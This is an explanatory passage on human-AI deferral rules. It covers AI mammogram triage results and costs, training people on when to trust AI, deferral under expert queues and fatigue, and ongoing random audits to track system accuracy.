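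In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) checked this for Transpara, the product that both trials used. They examined 24,427 screening mammograms at a US hospital and separated women with past breast surgery or a metal marker from a biopsy from everyone else.

| | Neither | Earlier surgery | Biopsy marker |
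|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Rated low risk | 63.9% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Rated elevated risk | 3.1% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Cancer among those rated elevated | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Cancers rated intermediate or elevated | 151 of 164 | 19 of 21 | 18 of 20 |

An elevated score was less than half as likely to mean cancer in the two smaller groups as in the main group. If radiologists skipped only low-risk examinations, as in AITIC, they would read 36% of examinations in the main group but 48% in the other two, although cancer was about equally common in all three. A hospital could reduce this difference by setting separate thresholds for the groups. But the system put 90% or more of cancers above the low-risk category in every group, so there is no clear sign that low scores are less safe after surgery. The smaller groups had only 21 and 20 cancers, so a sizeable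 difference could have gone unnoticed.

We can also put these figures into the deferral rule. Radiologists read all 14,984 low-risk examinations and found 9 cancers, or one per 1,665 readings, and missed another 8. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, estimate that one reading costs €2.70, because a radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads about 29 examinations in that time. At that price, human reading of low-risk examinations costs about €4,500 per cancer found, plus €371 for each unnecessary recall. This estimate is rough because it combines American results with Swedish prices, but it shows that the decision depends far more on the value of finding a cancer early than on the price of a radiologist's time.

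Lyth and colleagues reached a similar result for Linköping University Hospital, where two radiologists read examinations with scores of 8 to 10. In their model, AI support reduced reading costs by €20,703 per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening, slightly less than the €20,840 the AI system cost. All of the projected saving of €59,320 came from treating cancers earlier, since screening itself cost €552 more with AI support.

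### Do people follow the rule?

In AITIC's AI process, the system's low-risk rating was final. In many workplaces, a person sees the system's answer and decides whether to use it, and people often don't divide the work in the best way. Suppose the firm's lawyers replace a random quarter of the system's routine answers with their own and accept its answer on a random quarter of complex tasks. The overall success rate falls from 94.6% to 92.5%, less than a percentage point above the rate when the system does everything.

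Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach people where an AI system was reliable. Workers recruited online answered questions about short passages. During training, they tried selected examples, saw whether they and the system were right, and looked at features that similar examples shared. They then wrote down a lesson about when to trust the system. An algorithm chose the examples on the assumption that people would apply each lesson to similar cases and otherwise follow their existing habits. Around half the participants worked out where the system failed, and their performance improved.

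*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method that produces written rules in four steps, so people don't have to work out the lesson themselves.

1. Record how people answer without the system, and when they choose to rely on it.
2. Search for groups of similar cases in which a change of habit would prevent the most mistakes. Each group must be large enough to be worth teaching, and the same choice must be right for most of its cases.
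3. Have a language model describe each group, then improve the description using cases that it wrongly includes or leaves out.
4. Teach people the rules before they start work.

This training raised the accuracy of people working with the system by 5.2%, compared with no training, on a task of spotting traffic lights in unclear road images. It had no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, where showing people the recommendations without training made their results worse.

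Publishing a sliced record won't necessarily change what people do, so a firm should measure the success rate that people and the system achieve together. The firm could have software route the tasks instead, but then a lawyer who knows something unusual about a case couldn't step in. Or it could let lawyers overrule the software and record each time they do, which would show whether overruling it helps.

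### When the experts are busy

The deferral rule assumes that the choice on one slice doesn't affect the others, which stops being true when people can't keep up. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to experts who are always right but have a queue. Before each decision, the model answers the question 20 times, and the number of matching answers indicates its confidence.

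The main experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a mistake, 0.25 to an expert's review, and 0.03 to each question in the queue per round of waiting. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. With no queue, deferral would be worthwhile whenever the model's chance of being right was below 75%. The table adds the penalty for the new question's own wait.

| Questions already waiting | Expected wait in rounds | Cost of waiting | Defer if accuracy is below |
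|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 69% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 0.23 | 52% |
| 4 | 13.3 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 6 | 19.0 | 0.57 | 18% |

If more questions are on the way, the thresholds can be lower still, because each question deferred to a person may also delay later ones. A firm with a backlog should hand over only its weakest slices to people, then hand over more as the queue clears. A fixed list would waste people's time on quiet days and overload them on busy ones.

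Saketos and colleagues also show why a lower bound can be better than an observed rate. Their system starts with no data on how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. It gets data only when an expert answers a deferred question, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. If it relies on observed rates, a few lucky successes can make it stop deferring at one level of confidence, and it then gets no more results that could correct the mistake. With a lower bound, it keeps deferring and collecting results until there is enough evidence to stop.

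The bound is very cautious because it has to hold over the whole run. For 14 successes in 20 cases and a run of 100,000 questions, it puts the success rate at no less than about 17%, compared with 48% for the lower end of the Wilson interval. A less cautious version did better in all six experiments, in some cases with only a quarter of the avoidable loss. On medical exam questions, the two models tested were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers matched, and treating agreement as accuracy without checking it led to 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best method.

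### When the experts get tired

A person's success rate can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. At the law firm, if lawyers' success on complex tasks dropped from 85% to 75% late in the day, handing over a task would save only $20 in mistakes, less than the $50 their time costs.

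Mou and colleagues extended learning to defer so that the decision to defer also depends on the time or on the expert's recent performance. They tested it on small photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators.

| Annotator | Ordinary learning to defer | With recent results |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Second | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Third | 93.9% | 94.8% |

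The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, although there were only 200 per person and the smallest gain wasn't statistically significant. Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern over a session. Without any feedback on recent answers, the method kept at least 89% of the gain for each annotator. A firm could therefore get much of the benefit by slicing its staff's record by hours worked, which needs no new model. In a similar test on chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to compare, so the size of that gain is not a reliable estimate for real hospitals.

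Slicing the record this way also requires keeping data on how well individual people work at different times. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use this data to monitor staff, and recommend using it only to decide who gets a task.

### Results that deferral hides

Any deferral rule changes the record it depends on. If the law firm sends all complex tasks to people, the system's 70% success rate on them never gets updated. A new version might succeed on 95% of them without anyone finding out. On routine tasks, the firm stops learning how well people would do, and it may not notice if the system gets worse. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers gets little evidence of whether a tired expert has recovered, and they suggest deferring occasionally to check.

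The firm can avoid this by continuing the random trials described earlier after the rule is in place. If it has 1,000 complex tasks a month, the system could attempt 50 of them each month, chosen at random, in the background while people do all the work. If 95 of the 100 attempts succeeded after two months, the interval would be 89% to 98%. That is above a required level of 85%, so the firm could hand the slice over to the system. With 70 successes, the interval would be 60% to 78%, and people should keep the tasks.

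The firm can't grade the system against its staff's answers alone, though. If the system is right 95% of the time, staff are right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on only about 81% of tasks. A system graded by its agreement with staff would therefore score below 85%, despite being more accurate than they are. Someone else needs to settle the disagreements, which would be about 19 in every 100 tasks. The experts in Saketos and colleagues' model never make mistakes, so this problem doesn't arise there.

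Some work, such as negotiating with a client by email, can't run in the background. To find out when the system has improved, the firm would have to let it handle a few complex tasks for real. If the system was still at 70%, giving it a random 5% of complex tasks would lower the success rate on them by only 0.75 points and the overall rate by 0.15 points.

For routine tasks, the firm could have people independently do a random 40 of the 4,000 that arrive each month, or audit a random sample of the system's finished work. With a 97% success rate, the system would make about one mistake in 40 tasks. If the rate had fallen to 85%, the system would make about six, and the firm would have good reason to look more closely before leaving the slice to it for another month.
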